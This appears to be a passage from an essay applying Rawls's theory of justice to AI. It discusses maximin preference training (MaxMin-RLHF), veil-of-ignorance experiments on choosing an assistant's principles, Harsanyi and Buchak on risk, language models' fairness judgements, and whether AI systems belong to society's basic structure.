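2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it.

Once the groups settle, the developer trains the chatbot to maximise

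(lowest average reward of any group) − β × drift

Each round of training identifies the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the chatbot towards that group's preferences, while a penalty keeps the chatbot close to the starting model.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which they trained to continue film reviews. In the simulated preference data, an 80 per cent majority wanted positive reviews and a 20 per cent minority wanted short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive but long-winded reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. But the groups' preferences didn't really conflict, because the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about tone, so a short, positive review satisfied both.

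The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 played the annotators, in three datasets that each contained two groups with different preferences. When group A outnumbered group B by ten to one, a single reward model predicted A's choices correctly 71.6 per cent of the time and B's only 42 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The method for finding hidden groups sorted every user correctly after four rounds. GPT-4 then compared the trained chatbots' answers to 50 instructions with those of the original model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained chatbots won, for group A and then group B:

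| Training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Comparing MaxMin-RLHF with the last row overstates its benefit, because the method learned from equal numbers of users in each group. The middle row is the fairer comparison, and MaxMin-RLHF beats it by 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points for group B. Two points correspond to about one of the 50 instructions. Group A also gains slightly, so these results don't show what happens when helping one group hurts another.

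### Costly tastes and prejudiced preferences

Chakraborty and colleagues take their rule from Amartya Sen's work on social choice, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. They don't cite Rawls. In their wording, under the egalitarian rule, society should maximise the minimum utility of all individuals.

MaxMin-RLHF applies this rule to the average rewards of groups. Rawls also compared groups, but he defined them mainly by income and wealth, which he used as a rough proxy for most primary goods, according to *Rawls Responsibility and Distributive Justice*. MaxMin-RLHF groups people who like the same answers, and its worst-off group is the one that likes the chatbot's answers least. Rawls rejected preference satisfaction as a measure of who is worst off.

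He explained part of his reason in his 1982 essay *Social Unity and Primary Goods*. He compared a person who is content with milk, bread and beans with one who is miserable without fine wine and exotic food. A society that tried to raise the lowest level of satisfaction would have to spend more on the second person. Rawls would give both a fair share of primary goods and expect them to adjust their aims to what they can afford.

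The chatbot equivalent is a group that hardly any answer pleases. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) points out that if one reward is lower than the others for every possible answer, the maximin policy depends largely on that reward. The low scores may not mean that the group is dissatisfied. Adding five points to every score in a reward model leaves its predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons between answers alone can't show which of two groups is worse off. Wang and colleagues rescale the rewards before comparing them. This stops one reward model from dominating just because its scores are on a lower scale, but someone still has to decide whether equal scores mean that people are equally well off.

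Prejudice is a more serious problem. Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that principles of justice "put limits on which satisfactions have value". If some people enjoy seeing others with less liberty, a utilitarian has to count their pleasure, even if other people's suffering outweighs it, whereas Rawls gives it no weight. If a group of annotators wants a chatbot to insult immigrants, a polite chatbot earns a low reward from them, and the better it satisfies everyone else, the more likely they are to be the worst-off group. If they are, maximin would train the chatbot towards insults. Chakraborty and colleagues' method has no step to exclude such a preference.

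One objection to Rawls is that people are not to blame for their tastes. In the blog post *Expensive Tastes and Utility Monsters*, Studebaker reads Rawls as holding that people freely chose to cultivate their tastes, and denies that they did. But Rawls's view may not need that premise. According to *Justice and Solidarity* (2015), he determines what citizens must take responsibility for from the terms on which they live together, not from a separate theory of who chose what. Citizens who each receive a fair share can then expect one another to manage their own aims, wherever those aims came from.

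Someone with limited English may need short sentences to understand a letter about housing benefit, while someone else merely likes them. Both would choose the answer with shorter sentences, so a reward model trained only on their choices can't distinguish the need from the taste. A Rawlsian would give priority to the first person because the answer affects that person's income and opportunities, which Rawls counts as primary goods. To find such cases, developers would have to ask annotators what they use the chatbot for as well as which answer they prefer.

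### How developers draw the groups

Maximin can give a different result when the same people are grouped differently. Suppose the 10 per cent minority in the example of P and Q contains two camps, with 6 and 4 per cent of all users. Under P, each camp scores 0.2. Under Q, the larger camp scores 1.0 and the smaller one scores 0, so the minority still averages 0.6. If the developer treats the camps as separate groups, the lowest score is 0.2 under P and 0 under Q, so maximin now selects P. Regrouping users does not change the average over all of them.

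Developers can group annotators by demographic traits or by the choices they make. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) see problems with both methods. People who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, a person's preferences may change from one topic to the next, and very small groups provide too little data for training. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports that averaging preferences systematically underserves minorities, but it relies on fixed clusters and leaves more flexible ones to later work.

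Some datasets contain too little information to find the groups. If annotators split evenly between two answers, they may all be indifferent, or they may belong to two camps with strong and opposite views. Halpern and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that one comparison per person can't separate these cases, so a developer can't tell which answer an egalitarian rule would favour. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough. Collecting a second comparison would be inexpensive for companies, provided they also record which choices came from the same person.

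### When a very small group decides

Under maximin, a group with 1 per cent of users can determine the policy for everyone if it has the lowest reward. In practice, however, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that MaxMin-RLHF served small minorities badly. The method learns each group's preferences only from that group's data, so it estimates a small group's preferences poorly.

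The researchers repeated the film-review test with a majority that wanted short reviews and a minority that wanted positive reviews and, to a lesser extent, short ones. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority's average score was 0.673 when it made up 20 per cent of annotators and 0.590 when it made up 1 per cent. Maximin training with the true preferences, which the researchers knew because they had simulated them, gave 0.808.

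Their alternative learns features of good answers from all annotators together, then estimates how much each group values each feature. It raised the minority's score to 0.687 when the minority was 1 per cent and to 0.725 when it was 20 per cent. On school mathematics problems, where the minority wanted detailed, question-led explanations, this method did better when the minority was 10 per cent or less. MaxMin-RLHF did better at 15 per cent (0.317 to 0.277) and 20 per cent (0.296 to 0.270). Sharing data helps a group that has little of its own, but may blur the group's preferences once it has enough.

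A maximin policy may not satisfy the group it is meant for. If the estimate of a small group's preferences is wrong, the policy could make the chatbot worse for the majority and do little for the minority.

### Filters, floors and separate chatbots

One way to deal with prejudice is to limit which preferences count. Halpern and colleagues (2025) represent annotators by a small set of reward models, chosen so that the share of models favouring an answer matches the share of people who do. They prove that a developer can remove models that disagree with the population unusually often and still match the annotators' choices fairly closely.

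Rawls excluded satisfactions that depend on violating other people's rights, however common they are, whereas this filter excludes preferences that are unusual. It would remove the preferences of a harmless but very unusual minority and keep a prejudice that most annotators share. A more Rawlsian approach would first set rules against degrading or endangering people, then apply maximin only to the preferences that remain. Writing those rules requires a moral judgement from the developer that preference data can't supply.

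Another option is to guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximise the average. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that this amounts to maximising a weighted average that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. Suppose a developer can mix P and Q, and sets the minimum at 0.4. The best choice is then an equal mix, which gives the majority 0.8 and the minority 0.4, with an average of 0.76. Raising the minimum to 0.6, the highest level that both groups can reach, makes Q the best choice, so maximin is the strictest version of this method. With a lower minimum, the method resembles restricted utility, the stronger rival to the difference principle.

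Wojtowicz and colleagues tested satisfaction floors using the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Under both ordinary preference training and the policy with the highest average satisfaction, some people did worse than if the system had chosen between answers at random. Floors prevented this, but higher floors reduced average satisfaction more. The reduction came from accommodating a small number of people who would otherwise have fallen below the floor. This is the problem of costly tastes in real data, although the preferences alone don't show whether those people had unusual needs, objectionable views or just tastes that were hard to satisfy. The calculation also assumes that 15 features of an answer capture what people care about.

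The conflict would largely disappear if each group had its own chatbot. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) supports this with a proof that training a system for one fixed set of priorities rules out options it could keep by waiting to choose among answers until it knows the user's priorities. Halpern and colleagues suggest letting users pick from a few chatbots, or showing several answers side by side. They prefer a small number because a chatbot fitted to each individual could reinforce that person's views.

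Giving people different versions of a chatbot fits Rawls's view that people should be free to pursue their own aims, and it spares the majority the downsides of Q. It works for the length or tone of an answer, but not when the answer affects someone else. If a hospital uses a chatbot to help decide which patient gets a kidney, the patients can't each have a version that puts them first.

### How maximin compares with other rules

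*Projection Optimization* (2025) presents maximin as the limiting case of a wider family of ways to combine rewards. Some researchers defend averaging on principle; *The Sign Estimator* (2025), for example, cites a theorem of John Harsanyi. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), MaxMin-RLHF and several of its rivals make the choice of rule more explicit, but some of these methods are not yet settled practice.

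*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) compared three rules for combining the rewards of different groups, using small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The models had to match the opinions of people in different countries, or of different demographic groups in the United States. One rule averaged the groups' rewards, one used only the lowest reward, and an adaptive rule gave more weight to groups that had done badly in earlier rounds. For example, if two groups had past scores of 0.8 and 0.6, the adaptive rule would give the second group 88 per cent of the weight.

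For all three models, the adaptive rule produced a higher average score and a higher worst-group score than the minimum rule when the task was to predict how opinion was divided in each country. Training only on the lowest reward ignores the information in the other groups' rewards, and it can stall once the worst-off group improves. A Rawlsian can therefore prefer the adaptive rule, since the difference principle concerns how the worst-off group ends up and doesn't prescribe a training method.

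The results for American groups were more mixed. When the Llama model ranked possible answers, the worst-off group scored 0.294 under the minimum rule and 0.285 under the adaptive rule, but the minimum rule had a lower average, 0.434 compared with 0.499. Under strict maximin, the minimum rule is still better, because it raises the worst-off group's score by 0.009, even though it lowers the average by 0.065. With the Qwen model, the minimum rule had the higher average on one task, 0.823 compared with 0.780.

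Srewa and colleagues report that the adaptive rule improved the worst group's score by up to 28 per cent compared with averaging. Their average already gives every group equal weight, whatever its size. With equal weights, Q would beat P by 0.65 to 0.55 without a maximin rule, so a developer who finds maximin too extreme could still protect small groups this way.

Wang and colleagues tested another way to reach a maximin policy. They trained a separate chatbot for each preference and combined the chatbots' probabilities for each answer, with weights chosen to favor the lowest-scoring preference. On two models, this matched or beat MaxMin-RLHF with much less computing.

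Nash learning, another alternative, skips the reward model and looks for the policy that does best against its strongest rival in head-to-head comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report that, among methods that use only anonymous comparisons, it gives the best guarantee for average satisfaction in the worst case. It also maximises a minimum, but over rival policies rather than people. If 90 per cent of annotators prefer one answer to every other, Nash learning without a drift penalty always gives that answer, so it does not protect the other 10 per cent.

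The American opinion data also show that the worst-served group can be very different from Rawls's least advantaged. Srewa and colleagues plotted eight groups, including people who had not finished high school and people earning over $100,000. With the Gemma model and the adaptive rule, men had the lowest score. Since the survey records income, researchers could instead ask which rule works best for the poorest respondents, though a chatbot's agreement with their opinions would still be little evidence that it helps them find work or claim a benefit.

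## Choosing an AI assistant's principles behind a veil of ignorance

Preference training starts from what annotators already like. Rawls's original position suggests instead asking people to choose a principle before they know whether it will benefit them. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tried this in five studies with 2,508 people, who each chose a rule for an AI assistant in a game about harvesting trees. This approach takes only the procedure from Rawls, so people who follow it might choose something other than his difference principle.

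### The harvesting game

Each group had four fields, some dense with trees and some sparse. The researchers told players that their bonus would grow with the harvest from their own field, but afterwards paid everyone the maximum of £1.50. An AI assistant could add to the harvest. The player could instruct it either to collect as many trees as possible, which sent it to the dense fields, or to help the players who had started with the sparsest fields. Some players learned which field was theirs before they chose, and the others only afterwards. The other three members of the group were computer programs, though in most of the studies the researchers told players that these members were people.

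According to a chart in Gabriel and McKee (2023), *How can we build human values into AI?*, almost 75 per cent of players behind the veil chose to help the worst-placed. The chart's description gives a share of almost 25 per cent for players who knew which field was theirs, but the bar is also described as about half as tall as the other, which would make the share nearer 37 per cent.

Weidinger and colleagues compare the groups by odds instead. If 75 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another choose a principle, the odds are 3 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the odds ratio is 3. The ratio was 9.3 in the first study, which had 239 people, but 2.6 and 2.2 in two larger studies with about 890 people each, so the first result probably overstated the effect. In a fourth study, where the researchers truthfully told players that the other players were bots, the ratio was 4.5.

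The fifth study replaced the wording of the two instructions with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed players only bar charts of the outcomes. This time the difference between the groups could have been due to chance, so Gabriel and McKee overstate the result when they describe the pattern as consistent across all five versions. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a principle in words before they can reason about it morally. The phrase "most disadvantaged" may also have hinted at the right answer. Either way, a company that used this procedure could influence the result through its wording.

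### What happened when players learned their positions

After the harvest, each player received a random new field and said which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. The researchers were most interested in players whose first choice had brought them help but no longer would. In the second study, among players who had chosen to help the worst-placed and then moved to a dense field, 66 per cent of the veiled players repeated their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position. Among players who had chosen the largest total and then moved to a sparse field, only 29 per cent of the veiled players and 33 per cent of the others repeated theirs.

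Weidinger and colleagues connect this with Rawls's idea that people would still endorse their principles on reflection, once the veil was lifted. But the comparison favours the veil, because people who knew they had a sparse field may have chosen to help the worst-placed simply to get the help, and would have no reason to repeat that choice if given a dense field. The veiled group contains fewer such people, so it would seem more likely to keep its choice even if the veil had changed nobody's mind. The researchers also promised no money for the second answer, and the fourth and fifth studies found no reliable difference.

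The tests for risk and politics are more informative. In the first study, players' attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent of the variation in what they chose behind the veil. Political views accounted for 2.5 per cent when measured from liberal to conservative and 1.0 per cent when measured from left to right. Whether players mentioned fairness when explaining their choices accounted for 51.2 per cent. This is evidence against the popular summary of Rawls in which people behind the veil are only trying to avoid risk.

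The figure for fairness probably overstates its influence, because players gave their reasons after choosing. Anyone who has just told an AI to help the most disadvantaged is likely to call that fair. The players also reasoned differently from the parties Rawls imagined, who pursue the interests of the citizens they represent and rely on the veil to make the result fair. One player wrote about not knowing which field was coming, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone".

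### What would carry over to language technology

The assistant in the game collected trees and did not process language, but the kind of choice the players faced might carry over to language technologies. In that choice, limited help does more good in total if it goes to people who are already doing well. A company that can afford a thousand hours of new recordings for its speech recogniser faces a similar choice if a common accent has far more speakers than a badly served dialect.

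Other features of the game are harder to reproduce. Players got their fields at random just before the harvest, but people already know which dialect they speak. Researchers could address this by asking people to choose for an imaginary country with invented dialects. Trees are also easy to count, and every player wanted more of them, while speakers of African-American English disagree about whether they want software to use it.

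All the participants lived in the United Kingdom and spoke fluent English, so language technology serves them comparatively well. Their willingness to help the worst off is encouraging, but speakers of badly served languages had no part in the choice. In an interview with Nautilus, Weidinger and Gabriel called the work a proof of concept and said that choosing principles for AI also requires democratically legitimate channels.

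The studies offered participants only two principles. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that earlier laboratory work by Norman Frohlich and others found support for hybrid principles, which guarantee a minimum and then let the total grow. These are close to restricted utility, the rival that Rawls found hardest to answer, but participants in the harvesting game couldn't choose them. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman reported in 2019 that reasoning behind a veil favours the greater good. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, reviewed surveys and experiments and concluded that a majority won't necessarily support policies that give priority to the worse-off. They also found that people's preferences behind a veil differ from their preferences as a planner deciding for others, a role much more like that of developers.

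### Harsanyi's equal chances

John Harsanyi thought that rational people behind a veil would choose the highest average. He had used a similar thought experiment in 1953, before Rawls published his own. Suppose a society has n members with levels of well-being u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, and a chooser has an equal chance of being any of them. The chooser can then expect

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

which is the society's average well-being. If rational people maximise what they can expect, they will choose the society with the highest average. Harsanyi assumed equal chances because this gives everyone's interests the same weight.

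Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, attacked the cautious alternative, maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In his example, a New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago, which must be reached by plane. The worst result of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires the New York job however small the chance of a crash, and by the same reasoning it would forbid ever crossing a street.

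Harsanyi objected to the difference principle itself with a medical example. A doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug, and the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with it. Harsanyi thought that the difference principle would require the doctor to treat the cancer patient, who is worse off, and that common sense would favor treating the other.

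Rawls had considered a similar objection in *A Theory of Justice*. Suppose one option yields either 0 or n, and another yields either 1/n or 1. Under maximin, the second is always the better choice, even when n is a million and the guaranteed amount is a millionth. Rawls agreed that at some point this becomes irrational. He replied that such cases would not arise in practice, because equal liberties and fair opportunity would spread education and keep inequalities from becoming extreme. He also denied that the parties could assign probabilities to being one person rather than another.

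Harsanyi accepted that the two theories would usually recommend similar things. But he thought one could only compare them where they disagree, and that a theory has a serious problem if its most basic principle gives the wrong answer there. Rawls has a good reply to the antibiotic case, since it concerns two patients and not a society's institutions. Engineers who apply maximin to a product can't use that reply, because they are dividing accuracy among given groups of users. With no background guarantee of fair opportunity, a two-point gain for one group can mean a 27-point loss for another.

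### Buchak's intermediate view

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) keeps Harsanyi's assumption that people behind the veil have an equal chance of being anyone in society, but rejects his claim that rational people must maximise average utility. In Buchak's view, it can also be rational to give more weight to the worse possibilities. For a society, this means everyone's interests count, but those of the worse-off count more.

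Suppose a company can release one of three dictation tools. The table gives the hours a month that each tool would save two equally large groups of users, and its score under each of the three rules.

| Tool | Worse-off half | Better-off half | Average | Minimum | Buchak's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 12 | 7 | 2 | 4.5 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 4 | 5.25 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Tool A is best under Harsanyi's rule, C under maximin and B under Buchak's rule. Under Buchak's rule, the amount that everybody gets counts in full. Any gain above that amount goes to only some people and is weighted by less than their share of the population. The table uses one of Buchak's examples, in which the weight is the square of that share, so a gain for half of the users has a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Tool B therefore scores 4 + 0.25 × 5 = 5.25.

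B wins if the weight is between 0.2 and 0.4, A wins if it is higher, and C wins if it is lower. Buchak bases how cautious the chooser should be on a principle about taking risks for other people. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt a shoulder and is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. You might risk heat on your own shoulder, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for someone whose attitude to risk you don't know. Likewise, the chooser behind the veil should take the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Buchak considers maximin too cautious to be reasonable, but people can still disagree about where reasonable caution ends.

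Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects to using equal chances because the parties would have to know how many people would be in each social class under every principle they consider. He doubts that anyone could know this for a whole society. Even if someone could, he argues, the ideals behind Rawls's original position would be incompatible with giving the parties that information. He allows that Buchak's rule may suit other distributive questions, and choosing a dictation tool seems to be one of them, because a company can count its users. The harvesting game can't distinguish Buchak's rule from maximin, since they could both favour helping the worst-placed player. To tell the rules apart, researchers would have to vary how many trees the group loses for each one that player gains.

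### Smaller decisions and unclear boundaries

Unlike the parties in the original position, who can choose only once, a company can withdraw a bad keyboard update within days. Caution makes sense for software that translates between a doctor and a patient, because one mistake could be disastrous. It makes much less sense for software that recommends books, since a reader can put down a bad one, and a system that never took a risk would suggest only familiar books. Over many small decisions, good and bad results tend to even out, which favours Harsanyi's principle of maximising average utility.

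Losses from repeated decisions even out only if different people lose each time. A speaker of African-American English who gets poor suggestions today will probably get them tomorrow too, so that person's losses add up. Before treating a decision as low-stakes, a developer should check whether its errors keep falling on the same people.

It is also unclear who belongs behind the veil. Rawls did not face this problem, because his principles govern everyone in a society. The harvesting game had four players and no outsiders. But a speech recogniser in a hospital affects the nurses who dictate, the patients whose records it may get wrong, the typists it replaces and the taxpayers who fund it. If the developer considers only current users, it leaves out older Danes who have given up on speech recognition. Including everyone affected would be fairer, but some of these people have interests that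 no measure of accuracy captures.

### Letting an AI deliberate for people

Since people find it hard to set aside their own interests, Hutan Ashrafian proposed that an AI agent could write the social contract instead. Its algorithms would follow Rawls's theory, and it would have no class or family to favour. The proposal conflicts with Rawls's own view that fair terms of cooperation come from an agreement among the people who will live under them, as free and equal citizens who use their own sense of justice. People who accept a contract written by a machine have not made that agreement, even if they would have chosen every clause.

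Ashrafian would let people change the algorithm. But if they change it to suit themselves, the contract may no longer be fair. If they decide on the changes behind a veil of ignorance, they could have agreed on the contract that way too, without the agent.

Rawls's requirement of publicity is a further obstacle, because companies often treat training data and model design as trade secrets. Such secrecy may be acceptable for a private dictation app, but citizens could not check the reasoning of a secret system that set the terms of their society.

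In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) argues that a language model might reach impartiality by the opposite route from Rawls. A person behind the veil has to ignore their own identity, which critics doubt anyone can do. A model has no single class, sex or nationality to ignore, but it has learned from text by and about many kinds of people. Neuman calls this a "view from everywhere" and wants such a model to advise people, not govern them, because consulting a simulated community instead of the real one would be "technocratic ventriloquism".

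Neuman cautions that a model that gives fair-sounding answers might be applying something like Rawls's principles, averaging the opinions in its training text, repeating the views of educated English speakers, or using the inclusive language that its developers rewarded. To distinguish these explanations, Neuman suggests giving a model the same problem with no identity, with an assigned identity such as employer or worker, and with the instruction that it doesn't know who it will be. Using invented groups called Orins, Belans and Taves would keep the model from relying on what it has read about real ones. Neuman announces data in the abstract but reports no results in the paper.

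### How models divide resources

In a related study, *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told language models to imagine being one of four pirates who divide ten pieces of treasure. In one example, the whole treasure is worth $236 to the model's pirate, who gets a trophy and a jacket together worth $73. This share is proportional because it is more than a quarter of the total. The model had to say whether the share was acceptable or, in other versions, whether it wanted to swap with another pirate. Han and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of 150 people given the same problems.

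The models strongly favoured divisions in which no pirate would prefer another's share, and were much less willing than people to accept weaker guarantees. They readily made swaps that left both sides better off, but almost never gave up anything to benefit another pirate, which people sometimes did. The models' individual answers matched people's 55 to 67 per cent of the time in the main comparison, and more advanced models did no better. The models' answers also depended on how the researchers framed the question.

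Han and colleagues' findings count against the idea that a model is impartial because it has no stake of its own. When given a share to defend, the models defended it more consistently than people did. But the study didn't put the models behind a veil of ignorance, because it revealed which share was theirs. They may also have acted in their own interest as part of playing a pirate.

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested how 11 models decide other people's shares by having them choose between options that reflected four principles of medical ethics. All of them favoured justice most often, at rates from 57 per cent for Qwen3-14B to 70 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. When they favoured justice, they mostly chose equal shares and chose allocation by need less often. An equal division would be useless in Harsanyi's antibiotic case, where there is only enough of the drug to treat one patient.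 The difference principle doesn't require equal shares, so the models' agreement on justice is weak evidence about whether they would choose Rawls's principles.

Even a model that only gives advice can influence the outcome. According to *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), earlier research has established that language models have implicit political preferences and that exposure to those preferences changes how people distribute resources. If everyone behind a veil consulted the same model first, their agreement might partly reflect its preferences.

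### Whether unequal text allows an impartial view

A veil of ignorance works by withholding information. A developer can easily withhold from a model which position it is supposed to occupy, but withholding information can't remove the unequal influence of different groups on its training. Neuman points out that affluent, literate and well-connected people produce and preserve more text, that English has a privileged place in many collections, and that outsiders often write the descriptions of marginalised groups. A model could give the same answer whether it was told it was rich or poor and still have little information about what poverty is like for a Bodo speaker in India.

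People have blind spots too, and a model has probably been trained on descriptions of more kinds of life than any one person could learn about. It could help list who might be affected by a decision, or raise objections that a group of British volunteers had missed. Speakers of the languages concerned would then need to check its descriptions of them.

Combining many identities in one model also raises the same problem as combining many annotators in one reward model, because larger groups can outweigh smaller ones. Developers could add more text from neglected communities, but they would have to decide how much weight to give each community. They could weight communities by population, by disadvantage or equally, and Neuman accepts that none of these is neutral. People went behind the veil to decide how much each person's interests should count, but here developers must decide that before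 the model can start.

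## Google Books and chatbots as parts of society's basic structure

Google began scanning the collections of large libraries in 2004 and had copied more than 20 million books by 2013. People argued mostly about copyright and access, such as who could read the scans and at what price. Rawls's theory seems to fit that debate easily, since access to information looks like another good to distribute. In a 2014 doctoral dissertation, *Google Books as Infrastructure of In/Justice*, Anna Lauren Hoffmann focused instead on Google Books as infrastructure and connected it with two other parts of Rawls's theory, the basic structure and self-respect.

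Rawls thought self-respect was perhaps the most important primary good. He described it as a person's conviction that their plan of life is worth carrying out and their confidence that they can do so. Google Books could weaken someone's self-respect even if it gave them free access to every scan. A student who looks up the history of their community might find that the first few pages of results are all books by outsiders who despised it, and access to more books like these would not help.

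It is less clear that Google owes the student anything better. A bookshop can stock whatever its owner likes, and Rawls did not expect it to choose books for the benefit of the least advantaged. His principles apply to the basic structure of society, so Hoffmann's approach depends on whether a product can be part of that structure.

An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics centre, uses this limit to question whether algorithms can be fair at all. That goes too far, because people judge referees and teachers to be fair or unfair without thinking they belong to the basic structure. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) objects more narrowly that principles written for a whole society give little guidance in local cases, and that it is hard to see what a principle about freedom of speech implies for most machine learning. Buijsman replies that companies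 are part of society and affect how it is structured, so Rawls's wider aim is no reason not to use his principles on a smaller scale. But companies affect society to very different degrees, and a Rawlsian needs a way to tell which of their products matter.

### Gabriel's argument

Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, offers one. Iason Gabriel, who also worked on the harvesting game, was a researcher at DeepMind, an AI company, when he wrote the essay. His argument has four steps:

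1. Rawls's principles apply to the basic structure of society.
2. The basic structure consists of sociotechnical systems, in which people and technology together produce a stable practice.
3. AI increasingly shapes how these systems work.
4. Rawls's principles therefore apply to AI used in them.

The second step changes Rawls's picture more than it may seem to. *A Theory of Justice* mentions technology only three times, and the parties in the original position don't know how advanced their society's technology is. Gabriel points out that Rawls nevertheless had in mind a society with courts, a division of labour and a state able to collect taxes. Such institutions need record-keeping and other technology.

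For the third step, Gabriel lists software that helps decide who gets bail, welfare, public housing or a loan. Such software can change the practices it is used in. Gabriel cites the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's example of credit scoring, where labelling a borrower a risk makes default more likely because the lender then charges more interest, whereas an engineer's inspection of a bridge doesn't weaken the bridge. On a loan of 10,000, raising the interest rate from 5 to 20 per cent adds 1,500 to the first year's interest.

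The conclusion doesn't follow from these steps alone, because the difference principle doesn't apply to everything a welfare office uses, such as its chairs. Gabriel adds two grounds that he finds in Rawls. Principles of justice apply to a practice if society needs it to maintain background justice, which means stopping many separate transactions from adding up to inequalities that threaten people's equal standing. They also apply if the practice has a profound and pervasive effect on people's life chances. A chatbot that decides whether a welfare application is complete could meet both conditions, while one that gives the office's opening hours meets neither.

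### Four demands on a public chatbot

A public employment service is a good test case for the four demands that Gabriel derives from Rawls. Estonia already uses software to help decide what employment support people receive. Suppose an employment service introduces a chatbot that takes benefit claims and refers people to vacancies.

The first demand is publicity. For Gabriel, this requires that citizens can check how an institution works and accept the reasons for it despite their different moral beliefs. Shorter waiting times could be such a reason, but the supplier's profit is not. Gabriel also thinks developers have a duty to test their systems before release and explain the results in non-technical language. The employment service could publish how often its chatbot gives wrong advice in each language. Explaining a single refusal is harder, because a chatbot can write a fluent justification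 that had nothing to do with the decision.

Rawls's basic liberties include equal treatment under the law. The philosopher Tommie Shelby argues that prejudiced officials violate this liberty when they apply an institution's rules unevenly, and Gabriel extends the point to software. Two claimants with the same facts should get the same decision, even if they type in different dialects. Rawls allowed the list of liberties to vary with a society's technology. Gabriel suggests that the list may now need to include privacy, which would matter to people who tell a chatbot about their debts or illnesses.

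Fair equality of opportunity requires more than a chatbot that ignores dialect. If poor schools have left dialect speakers with fewer qualifications, a chatbot that treats everyone alike will refer them to worse jobs. Gabriel thinks AI in such a role should actively reduce such disadvantages, for instance by offering training. He admits that this may conflict with treating individuals consistently and leaves the conflict unresolved. Rawls's order of priority would favour consistency only if consistency in this case is a matter of basic liberty.

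The difference principle sets two standards. A system fails the lower one if it makes the worst-off people worse off than before. The higher one requires it to do as much for them as any alternative design. In the following invented example, the figures are the percentages of eligible people who receive their benefit:

| Design | Fluent English speakers | People with limited English |
|---|---|---|
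| Phone line only (the present system) | 70 | 55 |
| Chatbot only | 92 | 50 |
| Chatbot and phone line | 90 | 60 |
| Chatbot and interpreters | 85 | 68 |

The chatbot alone fails the lower standard, although more people might get their money overall. Keeping the phone line as well meets the lower standard but not the higher one, which requires interpreters. The standards still allow unequal results. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes hypothetical software that checks people with diabetes for a serious eye disease. Trained staff find 90 per cent of cases, while the software finds 97 per cent in one ethnic group and 100 per cent in everyone else. The software creates a gap, but it finds seven more cases in every hundred in the worse-served group. By Rawls's rule, that counts in its favour unless a better version is available.

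Gabriel does not think a government can introduce whatever AI it likes and compensate the losers through taxes. A cash payment can make up for a lost benefit, but it does not undo the experience of not being understood at a public office. Here his argument comes closest to Hoffmann's concern with self-respect.

Gabriel's version applies, questionably, to the least advantaged member of the system in which the AI is used, rather than the least advantaged group in society. This matters less for an employment service than for most products, because many of the service's users are poor.

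### Whether private companies are included

A public employment service clearly belongs to the state, but a company probably built the service's chatbot, and other companies screen job applicants with their own software. Rawls's writings support both sides of the question of whether companies belong to the basic structure. He included the organisation of the economy in it, but he also complained that libertarians treat the state like a private corporation and so have no place for a special theory of the basic structure, which suggests that he thought corporations were outside it.

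Westerstrand (2025), in *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems*, sets out the main positions on what belongs to the basic structure. On the coercive account, only institutions with legal power to compel people belong. Abraham Singer argues that companies should be left out because Rawls wanted people to be free to form associations and make their own agreements, and that the state should regulate companies instead. On the profound effects account, an institution belongs if it shapes people's lives deeply enough. Sandrine Blanc and Ismael Al-Amoudi include companies for this reason, partly because people depend more on them now that welfare states are weaker. Brian Berkey thinks justice applies to a company whenever its actions affect people's ability to live as free and equal citizens, whether or not it belongs to the basic structure.

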